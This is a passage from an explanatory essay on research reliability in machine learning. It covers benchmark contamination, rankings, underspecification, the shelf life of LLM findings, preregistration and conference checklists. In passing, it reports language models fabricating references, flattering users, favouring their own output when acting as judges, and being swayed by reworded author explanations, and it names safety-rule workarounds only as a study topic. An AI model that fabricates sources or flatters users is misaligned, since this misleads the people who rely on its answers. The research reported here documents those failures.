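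*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of familiarity by disguising the code in SWE-bench Verified. It reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. To check whether disguise makes any task harder, the paper also applied it to tasks that were newer than the models. The success rate on those tasks did not fall, although the agents had to do more work. This is good evidence that familiarity inflates scores on the older benchmark, and also evidence that most of the models' success does not depend on it.

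*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that contamination affects newer models' scores less. It inferred which tasks had fixes that were probably in a model's training data, partly by testing whether the model could complete rare pieces of code from the same project. Removing those tasks reduced success rates by a relative 40% for 2023 models, but by only 5% for 2025 models.

### Effects on scores and rankings

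Contamination and repeated use of a test can inflate every model's score without changing the ranking. The best-known evidence on repeated use comes from image recognition, where by 2019 researchers had been tuning models on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models ranked in nearly the same order.

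It is tempting to blame the drop on overuse of the old test images. Recht and colleagues split it into three parts. If $A_S$ and $A_{S'}$ are a model's accuracies on the old and new test sets, and $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ its accuracies on the wider populations of images behind them, then

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'}).$$

The first bracket is the inflation from tuning on the old test set, the second is the difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the third is luck in drawing the new images. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, luck could account for only about one percentage point.

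Each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7, so newer, more accurate models tended to lose less. If tuning on the old images had caused most of the drop, newer models should have lost more, because researchers had had longer to adapt them to those images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, favouring images that human annotators more often matched to the label. With the easiest images, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. They could not rule out that overuse of the old tests had inflated every model's score by the same amount, but that would not have changed the ranking.

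Xiao and Cheng (2026) found a similar result for language models in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They compared how 47 public models ranked on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.997, where 1 means an identical order, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect cheating, since a model deliberately trained on one maths benchmark's questions dropped 17 places when tested on paraphrases. But it would miss a developer who also trained on paraphrases, and the 47 models are from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5.

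A stable overall ranking is also weak evidence about which of two models with similar scores is better. Xiao and Cheng found an unusual advantage on the original questions in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on the maths benchmark GSM8K, was 16 points when measured against paraphrases and 6 when measured against newly written questions. Even 6 points is more than many published improvements.

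## Results that do not carry over to other models, data or times

A finding can be free of leakage, hold across seeds and beat a well-tuned baseline, yet still fail when someone uses different software, starts from a different model or tries it two years later. This can happen even if the researchers made no mistake. Often the result was true in their experiment, but readers assumed it applied more widely.

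### Changes to the transformer

Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. Researchers have proposed many modifications to it, usually with experiments that show an improvement, but few came into wide use. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reimplemented more than 40 of them in one codebase. They compared each with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters, using the same training text and almost always the same hyperparameters. They tested the models on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

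Most of the modifications did not meaningfully help. SwiGLU, a small change to a formula inside each layer, clearly did. After a short training run, the loss was 2.127 with SwiGLU and 2.182 without it, while the baseline's loss varied by only about 0.005 between runs. The successful modifications were mostly similarly minor changes, changes that made the model larger or slower, or methods that their inventors had developed in the same codebase. The success of this last group suggests that a method can depend on details of the software it was developed in. But several of the researchers had also invented methods in that group, so they may have implemented their own methods better than the others.

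Bad reimplementations could also explain the failures. Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct. Tuning is a more serious objection, since Wen and colleagues later showed that comparing optimizers with shared settings can be unfair to some of them. Narang and colleagues argue that a useful modification should not need delicate tuning. They also tried to improve one design, the Universal Transformer, by testing 25 other configurations. Only two beat the first attempt, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the baseline. This result does not show whether different configurations would improve the other designs.

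The effect of a modification could also depend on the task. Transparent attention, for example, scored slightly higher than the baseline on translation (26.8 compared with 26.6) but far lower on language understanding (54.3 compared with 71.7). Someone who tested it only on translation would not have seen the lower score.

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, ran a similar comparison on models with 1.2 billion parameters. By then SwiGLU was part of the baseline. They tested 19 modifications (their count of 20 includes the baseline) and averaged accuracy over 12 tasks. Six modifications scored above the baseline by more than the noise, six scored below it by more than the noise, and seven were within the noise. Only two of the improvements remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. One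 of these, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds.

Even the other one, Softpick, is less certain than its 0.9-point gain makes it look, because the correction treats a standard deviation estimated from three baseline runs as exact. Zhao and colleagues also report a t-test that allows for this uncertainty, with a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying by 19, the number of comparisons, gives about 0.10, which is not significant. The worst failures are beyond doubt, though. The sigmoid attention modification had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its accuracy was 16 points lower, so measuring only loss would have missed the damage.

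The success of a whole model is weak evidence that any one of its components helps, though engineers sometimes rely on it. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, checked 40 technical reports on openly released language models and found that only 19 of their 73 claims of novelty were backed by a controlled comparison of the model with and without the new component. Only four of the reports mentioned more than one training run. The untested components may still help.

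### Random rewards and the choice of model

The random-reward result mentioned earlier depends on the model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts problems and earns a reward when a program confirms its answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct rewards with poor or meaningless ones and measured how much Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500. Rewarding wrong answers raised its score by 24.1 points, rewarding at random by 21.4, and rewarding the right format by 13.8, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. On this model and test, correct rewards added only 7.7 points more than random ones.

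The effect did not carry over to other model families. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME exam.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to a limit in the training algorithm on how much one update can change each token's probability. Once a token's probability has risen past the upper limit, rewards that would raise it further have no effect, but those that would lower it still do. With a limit of 20%, this can happen to a rare token but not to one with a probability of 0.9, because 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1. Random rewards therefore tend to hold back rare behaviour and strengthen what the model already does often. For Qwen, that included reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to help with maths.

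Other researchers attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model or, like Wu, Zhang and colleagues, to memorised test questions. Some argue that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that a few models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. The prompt alone can have a large effect. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the original team describes a meaningless prompt that improved Qwen's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

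Even the claim that a method works on Qwen but not on OLMo may be too broad. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that when two versions of OLMo-2 were trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, one changed more than the other. When the researchers replaced the problems with random tokens, the outcome depended strongly on whether a maths instruction accompanied the tokens.

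This undermines papers that tested a new type of reward only on Qwen models. The reported gains may be real but have little to do with the new reward. Training the same model with random rewards would show how much of the gain occurs without the new reward, and training a model from another family with the new reward would show whether the gain carries over.

### Models with equal test scores

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that two models with the same design and training data are often not interchangeable, even when they get nearly the same score on held-out examples. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

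Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard forecasting model, an infected person passes the disease to $\beta$ people a day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Early in the epidemic, the number of infected people $I$ grows as

$$I(t) \approx I(0)\,e^{(\beta - 1/D)t}.$$

Early case counts determine the growth rate $\beta - 1/D$, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. If one fitted model has $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 5$, and another has $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 10$, both have a growth rate of 0.3 and fit the early data equally well. But the first predicts that 23% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 40%. The fitting program returns one or the other depending on its arbitrary starting values. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits with predicted peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

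A neural network has far more parameters and so far more ways to fit the same data. D'Amour and colleagues look for underspecification in four steps:

1. They train several models with the same design and data, changing only something arbitrary, such as the seed.
2. They check that the models get nearly the same score on the ordinary test set.
3. They run stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. A stress test may score groups of people separately, use altered data such as noisy images, or change one detail of an input to see whether the answer changes when it should not.
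4. They check whether the models differ on the stress tests, and whether the ordinary score predicts how each one does.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. Their ImageNet accuracy was 75.9%, with a spread of 0.11 points, but these similar scores left substantial uncertainty about how each copy would perform on altered images. They also found this problem, which they call underspecification, in models for medical imaging, language and patient records.

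D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye, each from a different choice of genetic variants. Many variants occur together, so a model can use any one of a group of them about equally well. The models did about equally well on British test subjects, but their performance varied much more on a group classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, so a model's score on the British subjects was a poor guide to its score on the others. A standard rule for choosing variants did slightly better than random choices on the British subjects and no better on the "non-British" group.

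Recht and colleagues found that image classifiers kept nearly the same ranking on new test sets. This need not contradict the result above, because their classifiers differed widely in accuracy and their new images were collected by a deliberately similar process. A test score can distinguish good designs from bad ones without helping to choose between models with almost the same score.

Underspecification differs from a systematic flaw in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. Ink was a useful clue in the training images, so every well-trained copy was likely to use it. Differences between hospitals can mislead a model in the same way. Retraining with a new seed will not fix such flaws, so the team needs different data. With underspecification, some copies may behave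 well and others badly, so a team could train several and use stress tests to choose one. It should then confirm the choice on fresh stress tests, for the same reason that researchers keep a test set separate from the validation set.

The results of a published stress test also apply only to the copy of the model that the researchers tested. If a company retrains the model from the paper's code, or retrains its own model every month on new data, it has to run the stress tests again, even if the ordinary score has not changed.

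### How long findings about language models last

Companies that use someone else's language model do not choose its seed, but they do get a different model whenever the developer replaces it. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested how well published claims survive this. They took 50 widely cited claims about language models and repeated the experiments on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, they fitted a trend to the results by release date and used it to calculate a relative effect size:

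$$e = \frac{\text{fitted effect in models as of September 2026}}{\text{effect in the original paper}}.$$

A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as the paper reported, and 0 means it is gone. Queen and Zou call a claim expired if a fifth or less of the effect remains.

The rate at which one model fabricated references did not carry over to later models. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. If the effect is measured as this rate, the claim expires once the trend in the rate falls to 11%. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a reference.

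| Verdict | Claims | Share | What the claims were about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Mostly failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of a long text, or abandoning a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Social biases, invented names of software packages, and prompts that get round a model's safety rules |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgement |
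| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Models that favour their own output when they act as judges, praise that follows the user's preference, and uneven choices of "random" numbers |

One expired claim was that models prefer abstracts written by AI, but the fitted trend now points the other way. According to Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, expired claims lasted about 16 months on average, but a tendency to reason for too long about simple arithmetic disappeared about six weeks after publication. This average excludes claims that still hold, so it understates how long a typical claim lasts.

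The 44% is not an estimate for all research on language models, because widely cited claims are often about embarrassing failures, which developers have a strong reason to fix. Queen and Zou also reused the original set-ups, so some effects may have faded because newer models were trained on public discussion of those prompts. A model trained on many articles about the number of r's in "strawberry" may still miscount letters in different words.

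The one-fifth threshold is also a convention, and it measures change rather than harm. If the share of fake references fell from 55% to 10%, the claim would count as expired, but a law firm could hardly accept one fake reference in ten. Queen and Zou also point out that an expired effect can remain strong in an individual model, because whether it counts as expired depends on the overall trend.

### Expired findings and false ones

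An expired finding was correct about the models that the researchers tested but no longer describes current ones, whereas a false finding was wrong from the start, for instance because of data leakage or a lucky random seed. Researchers can tell them apart by repeating the experiment on the original model. If the effect appears there but not in newer models, the finding has expired. If a sound repeat does not find the effect in the original model, the finding was probably false. This test is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the original model, and a failure on newer models alone does not show whether the finding expired or was false.

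Some papers report a correct result but draw a conclusion that is already too broad when they are published. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post on Queen and Zou's study, describes an April 2026 paper which concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain exam questions. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner does not fault the experiment and notes that the paper acknowledges this limitation. The result about GPT-4o may be sound, but it was never good evidence about generative AI in general.

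It is also easy to mistake a change in a model's behaviour for a change in its ability. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. VentureBeat's *Not just in your head ChatGPT's behavior is changing say AI researchers* reported that the model's success rate fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, under the same product name. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that the model had become less capable. It had begun to respond differently to certain prompts, and users needed slightly different ones to bring out the same ability. The change could still have suddenly broken a product that used a fixed prompt.

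Benchmarks can also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular benchmarks of factual accuracy that contained outdated answers. A model can be marked wrong for giving the current answer, so its score may fall as its knowledge improves.

### Using a paper about an older model

Product teams seldom use the model that a paper tested. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from Vercel, which hosts web applications. In these data, the half-life of AI models in use was about six weeks, and most traffic went to models less than two months old. The paper that Turner criticises was published about four months after submission, so even a study of the newest model would have been out of date for most of these users when it appeared.

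*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) lists accuracy, rankings, cost and claims about what a system cannot do among the findings that age fastest, while findings about people, institutions and how work is organised may stay useful for longer. Reiter (2026), in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, sees little point in ranking models that will be obsolete by the time anyone reads the table. He has more confidence in behaviour that many models share. A finding that holds across many models will probably hold for another current model, but it is less certain to last, since even strong models once miscounted letters.

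An outdated warning can also do harm. A team that still believes a model will invent half its references may reject a useful product, or pay people to check for a fault that has become rare while they overlook a more common one. The team can rerun the original paper's test on its own model, adding new questions of the same kind and some from its own users. If the fault does not appear, the team has grounds to relax its checks, at least until the model changes.

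A warning based on older models may still apply to newer ones. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) mentions a study, led by a Brown University researcher, which found that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards. Many of the models in the study, such as GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku, are outdated. Newer models may or may not have the same problem, so a company that wants to offer AI therapy would have to test them itself. Some warnings have become more relevant over time. For example, a team that uses a language model to grade its own answers has more reason to worry about favouritism now than when researchers first reported it.

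## What it means to treat a result as exploratory

Treating a result as exploratory means taking it as a reason to run a proper test, not as the outcome of one. Researchers developing a method try variants, drop the ones that fail, and settle on settings and datasets as they go. It would be hard to invent anything otherwise. But the final comparison in their paper often reads as if they had set out to test the hypothesis that this particular method would win.

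### Exploration that looks like confirmation

In *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) trained ten well-known image-recognition designs on six datasets, with ten seeds for each combination. On MNIST, an easy collection of handwritten digits, the ranking of the designs changed greatly from seed to seed. The ranking was more stable on the harder CIFAR-100, though it took several seeds to find that out.

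Bouthillier and colleagues contrast exploratory research with confirmatory research, which they call empirical. When nearly all research in a field is exploratory, whole lines of work can collapse because they rest on weak findings, but a field that does almost only confirmatory research discovers little that is new. Bouthillier and colleagues say they do not know the right balance, but they think deep learning has too little confirmatory research.

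Bouthillier and colleagues give the example of batch normalisation, a 2015 technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the drift in each layer's inputs as earlier layers change. Bouthillier and colleagues consider the original experiments far too limited to support that claim. The technique did help large networks, but a 2018 study found that the explanation was probably wrong. By then, other researchers had published several more kinds of normalisation. The 2015 paper was very valuable as exploration, but someone should have tested its explanation sooner.

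Herrmann and colleagues argue that most experimental work in machine learning is exploratory but is presented as confirmatory. One sign is the routine use of significance tests on benchmark scores. A test's 5% error rate holds only if the researchers chose the comparison without looking at the results, so trying out variants of a method first largely invalidates it. Significance tests also assume a random sample from a population. Nobody draws benchmark datasets at random or has defined the population they would come from, and more runs cannot fix this.

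Lange and colleagues also class a method's first evaluation as exploratory. Its inventors know it better than they know competing methods, and they want it to perform best. They may have developed it on the same datasets they later use to evaluate it, which is a form of data leakage. An auditor could easily miss this because the released code usually doesn't include the discarded variants. Nobody yet knows enough about a new method to plan a rigorous test of it.

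Lange and colleagues also surveyed 115 articles from two biostatistics journals that evaluated statistical methods. None of the articles described any of the work as exploratory or confirmatory, and only one stated its hypotheses explicitly. Many authors reported that their results were "as expected" without having written down what they expected. In 92% of the articles, the authors evaluated a method they introduced in the same article. Both journals favour new methods, and biostatistics is only a related field, so the exact figures may not apply to machine learning.

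These researchers object to exploratory work that isn't labeled as such, but none of them wants less exploration. Lange and colleagues endorse a default from preclinical medicine, where a study is treated as exploratory unless its authors explicitly say it is confirmatory. Herrmann and colleagues want more experiments that aim to understand how a method behaves without promoting a new one. They say that reviewers often reject such work for lack of novelty.

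### What a positive result is worth

A short calculation shows how much the label matters. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of new ideas really work. A study detects a working idea with probability $w$, its power, and reports a win for a useless idea with probability $\alpha$, its false-positive rate. The share of positive results that are true is then

$$\frac{\pi w}{\pi w + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 ideas work. Suppose the tests now have a power of 50%. If researchers fix their analysis in advance and keep the false-positive rate at 5%, they get 50 true positives and 45 false ones, so 53% of the positives are true. If flexible analysis raises the false-positive rate to 30%, they get 270 false positives, and only 16% of the positives are true.

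Reaching 30% does not take much flexibility. Seven independent comparisons with a 5% error rate are enough, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example with 20 datasets. Real alternatives overlap, because they use the same models and often the same data, so more than seven would be needed. Flexibility also gives a good idea more chances to look good, but even if that raised the power to 100%, only 27% of the positives would be true.

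Now suppose that independent teams test all 320 positives from the flexible studies, with 80% power and a 5% error rate.

| Evidence for the idea | Ideas that work | Ideas that do not | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A win in a planned analysis | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| A win in a flexible analysis | 50 | 270 | 16% |
| A flexible win, then an independent confirmation | 40 | 13.5 | 75% |
| A flexible win, then a failed confirmation | 10 | 256.5 | 4% |
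| A flexible win, then a second flexible win (80% power, 30% error) | 40 | 81 | 33% |

One sound confirmation raises the chance that the idea works from 16% to 75%. It multiplies the odds by 16, the ratio of power (80%) to false-positive rate (5%). A second study as flexible as the first multiplies the odds by less than 3.

The percentages in this example are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many ideas work. If half of them do, 63% of the flexible wins are true before confirmation and 96% after it. Confirmation is therefore most useful in areas where good ideas are rare. However, ten working ideas fail the second test and may never get another chance. Lange and colleagues accept that exploratory studies should avoid missing things that might work, and that confirmatory studies should weed out the false positives before anyone spends more on them or uses them in practice.

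### Neutral comparisons and phases of evidence

A neutral comparison study is the most direct way to confirm that one method is better than another. The researchers compare existing methods, ideally ones that they did not invent and that they know roughly equally well. They choose the datasets, measures and tuning rules in advance and keep to them. Some of the re-evaluations of language models and image search described earlier come close to this.

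Lange and colleagues also suggest that the people who analyse the results work without knowing which method is which, and that researchers bring in someone who knows the less familiar methods. The written protocol should justify the number of datasets, since a handful can rarely settle a general claim. It should also state what happens if a method crashes or fails to converge. Otherwise the researchers have to decide whether to drop a dataset after seeing which method that would help.

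Neutral researchers have less reason to pick a convenient design, but their ranking of methods may still depend on the design they picked. One neutral study, which some of the same researchers worked on, asked whether molecular data, such as gene activity, improve predictions of cancer survival over clinical data alone. The team fixed most of the datasets, variables and methods beforehand but had to make some decisions along the way. A simple statistical model that used only clinical data did about as well as any other method, and an independent group later corroborated some of the findings. But when Nießl and colleagues varied the datasets, the performance measure and the way of combining results in a follow-up, almost any method could end up at almost any rank. Repeating the analysis under several reasonable designs would show readers how much the ranking depends on the design.

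Nobody could afford a thorough neutral study of every new idea. Herrmann and colleagues point to a proposal by Heinze and colleagues, who divide research on statistical methods into four phases modelled on drug development:

1. Researchers propose an idea and support it with reasoning or proofs.
2. They test it in a narrow setting.
3. They or others test it in a wide range of settings and on various outcomes.
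4. Further studies establish when the method is preferable to others, when it is not, and what its pitfalls are.

A typical paper that introduces a method belongs in the first or second phase. The random-reward experiments on Qwen models were second-phase work, and the mistake was to read them as evidence about language models in general. Phases also limit spending, because only ideas that do well in cheap tests go on to expensive ones. But no one has the power to reject a training method for skipping a phase, as drug regulators can with a medicine.

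Some psychologists argue that a field without strong theories is too immature for confirmatory research, and Herrmann and colleagues think this is true to some extent of machine learning. But the lack of strong theories may be less of an obstacle than this implies. Lange and colleagues point out that large clinical trials are plainly confirmatory even when nobody has a good theory of why the drug works, because researchers know from earlier phases exactly what to test.

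### Preregistration

Preregistration means depositing a time-stamped plan before running a study, so that readers can compare the plan with the paper. It is common in medicine and psychology. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) proposes it for research on language processing, but exempts exploratory work, where the goal is to find out what is possible.

Preregistration can leave machine learning researchers free to experiment, which they have to do to get a model to work at all. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) propose a two-part form in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*. Before training, researchers write down the question, the outcome to predict, the inputs, the data split, the measures of success and the baselines. They can then train and tune as they like. Before opening the test set, they fill in the second part with the final model, its seed and hyperparameters,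 any changes to the original plan, and whether they have already seen the test data. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests registering the tuning procedure instead of the settings it will produce, which also leaves some freedom.

The first part of the form matters because researchers can mislead readers without misusing the test set. Hofman and colleagues describe an earlier study of how often people share posts on social media. A model can predict whether a post will get at least ten shares with nearly 100% accuracy, because few posts do and "no" is nearly always right. A model that uses the same data to predict the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both tasks could publish the first as a success and leave out the second.

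Hofman and colleagues tried the form on six doctoral students, who each had a 90-minute session to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to one option instead of listing what they might try. One student registered a plan to fill gaps in the data with the mean, later decided that the most common value would be better, but kept to the plan. When asked what they would do if the test score was disappointing, three students said they would respect the plan. The other three described changing the model and going back to the test data, which the form is meant to prevent.

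The trial involved a small group from one university, with no comparison group, and the question was hypothetical. It shows that the form is usable and that some researchers need more than a form to understand its purpose, but not whether preregistered results are more reliable.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the objections to preregistration as a dialogue. One objection is that researchers can explore the data first and then register what they found. This is hard to rule out in a field where most papers reuse public datasets, and allowing only one preregistered study per dataset would exclude nearly everyone. One speaker replies that the field would benefit from more new test sets anyway. Another objection is that preregistration might push students towards safe projects with predictable results.

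In another of their examples, two invented researchers, Ann and Bob, both expect the same technique to beat its rivals. Ann finds that a different technique does better, and misdescribes her work by publishing this as if she had predicted it. Bob gets the same result but keeps looking for datasets until his favourite wins, so he misleads people about which technique to use. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that researchers should be free to reclassify a preregistered study as exploratory. Ann could then publish what she found without claiming to have predicted it, and Bob would have less reason to search for datasets that favour his technique.

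### What the preregistration workshops produced

Some machine learning researchers have tried a stronger version, in which reviewers accept or reject a paper based on its question and design, before its authors run the main experiments. The authors then publish the results, whether positive or negative. Other fields call this a registered report. *The pre-registration workshop*, by the organisers Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, argues that conferences reward high scores and leave out negative results, so other groups waste time repeating the same failures. The format had a small trial in computer vision in 2019, followed by workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021.

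The first of these led to a volume of results, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2021). In at least four of the 23 papers that PMLR lists, the main idea failed:

- Three features of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, did not make a simulated network significantly harder to fool with altered inputs.
- A hybrid of a neural network and a quantum circuit achieved nothing meaningful on two Atari games.
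- A method for correcting a network's predictions after conditions change did not significantly improve them.
- Limiting the number of learning rules in a network, which the researchers had expected to help it adapt, led to poor performance.

Other papers reported successes, including one that claimed the best score so far on a video-generation task. The format can also get negative results into print, in some detail. The cerebellum paper, for example, went on to suggest that neuroscientists try the same attacks on real brains.

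The 2021 workshop is less encouraging. It accepted ten proposals, according to its website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, but dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* lists only three papers with results. The other seven teams may have published elsewhere, run out of time or lost interest after a bad result. Early acceptance did not ensure that readers of the proceedings would learn how the experiments turned out. By 2023, Søgaard and colleagues saw little sign that the workshops had changed practice. The workshops also provide no evidence on whether preregistered findings replicate more often than ordinary ones, because that would require trying to replicate both.

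### The case for fast, benchmark-driven research

Machine learning has made enormous progress with very little use of these practices, which is the best argument against adopting more of them. The statistician David Donoho attributes the field's speed to shared data, shared code and public challenges, which let many teams work on the same task and build on each other's solutions. Hofman and colleagues cite Donoho on the value of standard tasks and accept that a researcher who works on an established benchmark has fewer choices to make than one who has to define the problem first.

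Much of the evidence supports Donoho. Kapoor and Narayanan could correct the civil-war studies because the code and data were available, and open software allowed Limozin and colleagues to trace a false advantage to two bugs. But sharing code and data only makes such checks possible, and the paper on those bugs came out more than a year after one of them had entered a popular library. Researchers in metric learning used common benchmarks and still reported more than a decade of gains that mostly disappeared in a fair comparison.

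Moritz Hardt, who works on benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends them because rankings often hold up even though researchers constantly break the textbook rules about test sets. The new ImageNet test sets and the paraphrased language-model benchmarks described earlier both support this. But a stable ranking is weak evidence that a small difference between systems is real. It also compares whole systems, so it doesn't show whether a gain came from the single new component that a paper may credit.

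Other researchers can also do the filtering, by trying a new method and dropping it if it does not help. This works surprisingly well. Most of the transformer modifications that Narang and colleagues tested had not been widely adopted and did not help, while SwiGLU helped and was widely adopted. Batch normalisation also spread because it worked, long before researchers understood why.

If such informal trials have the rates given earlier for single-run comparisons (25% power and 10% false wins), one win multiplies the odds that a method works by 2.5, and three independent wins multiply them by about 16, as much as one thorough confirmation. But this holds only if people who tried the method and failed also report it. If 30 teams try a useless method, about three will see it win, and those three are the most likely to write about it.

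Adoption also tests little beyond whether a method is good enough to keep. The wrong explanation of batch normalisation lasted through about three years of heavy use, and several teams adopted the poorly tuned optimizer settings of the GPT-3 recipe. Waiting for adoption to show whether a particular model is accurate or safe means testing it on the people who use it. Hofman and colleagues expect practitioners who collect new data every day to discover eventually that a model has overfitted its test set. That is reasonable for a model that predicts tomorrow's sales, but less reassuring when the outcome takes years to appear.

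On balance, the defenders are right about the field as a whole and about large differences between systems. But their evidence does not make a modest gain in an individual paper more credible, and readers usually have only that paper to judge by.

### Studies that are partly both

Another objection is that nobody can apply the labels consistently. Søgaard and colleagues discuss a study that found that what a multilingual language model learned in one language carried over best to similar languages. The researchers could hardly have listed all such patterns in advance, so the work looks exploratory. But the same experiment would have looked like a test of this pattern if they had cited an earlier paper that suggested it, and authors can search for such a paper after they have their results.

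Herrmann and colleagues describe a continuum between exploratory and confirmatory research, with few studies at either end. The cancer-survival benchmark falls in between and is what some statisticians call "rough" confirmatory work. The team had a definite question and fixed most of the design, but reported its significance tests with great caution. Lange and colleagues note that a single study can contain both kinds of work, so they recommend labelling each part separately. They could not reliably classify the articles in their own survey, partly because the articles left out necessary information.

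That information is more useful than the label "exploratory". In the invented example, a reader deciding how much to trust the eight-item lead would ask how many versions of the training method the team tried, whether it had used the same 1,000 items during development, and when it chose this benchmark. The team can answer these questions in a few sentences, even if people disagree about whether to call the study exploratory.

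## What peer review, checklists and audits catch

Authors can put those answers in the paper, and since 2019 the main machine learning conferences have increasingly asked them to. NeurIPS was the first, and it gave authors a checklist, adopted a policy on sharing code, and invited the community to try reproducing its papers (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, 2020).

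In ordinary peer review, a few volunteers read the manuscript, and the outcome depends a good deal on who they are. In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs sent 10% of submissions to two independent groups of reviewers, with a target acceptance rate of 22.5%. One group rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. If they had chosen at random, the expected figure would have been 77.5%, so review was better than chance. Even reviewers who agree may all miss a bug in the code, because they are reading only the manuscript.

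Authors answer the checklist's questions themselves, on matters such as how they split their data and what range of hyperparameters they tried. A reviewer can therefore use it to see that a paper leaves out the range, but not that the code used a different one. The answers can also mislead. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) cites a test in which an AI assistant assessed NeurIPS checklists more favourably after the authors' explanations were rewritten, although the manuscripts had not changed.

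Under its 2019 code policy, NeurIPS expected code only for accepted papers, and only by the deadline for the final version. About 40% of authors said they had included code with their original submission. In a survey after the review period, reviewers reported in 5,298 responses that a paper had come with code. They had looked at the code in 2,255 of these cases and found it useful in 1,315, about a quarter of the 5,298. This pleasantly surprised the organisers, but looking at code is much less work than running it.

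### Documentation before and after checklists

AI researchers now share much more of their code and data than they did in 2014. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read all 56,800 papers published at five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The model checked each experimental paper for seven items: code, public data, the data split, pseudocode, hardware, software versions and experimental settings. The share of papers with both code and public data rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with at least five of the seven items from 8% to 43%.

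Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They did not rerun any of the papers. They took the two success rates from Gundersen's study of highly cited papers, one for papers with code and data and one for papers with data alone, and applied them to each year's papers. If $c$ is the share with both and $d$ is the share with public data only, the estimate is

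$$\hat r = 0.86\,c + 0.33\,d.$$

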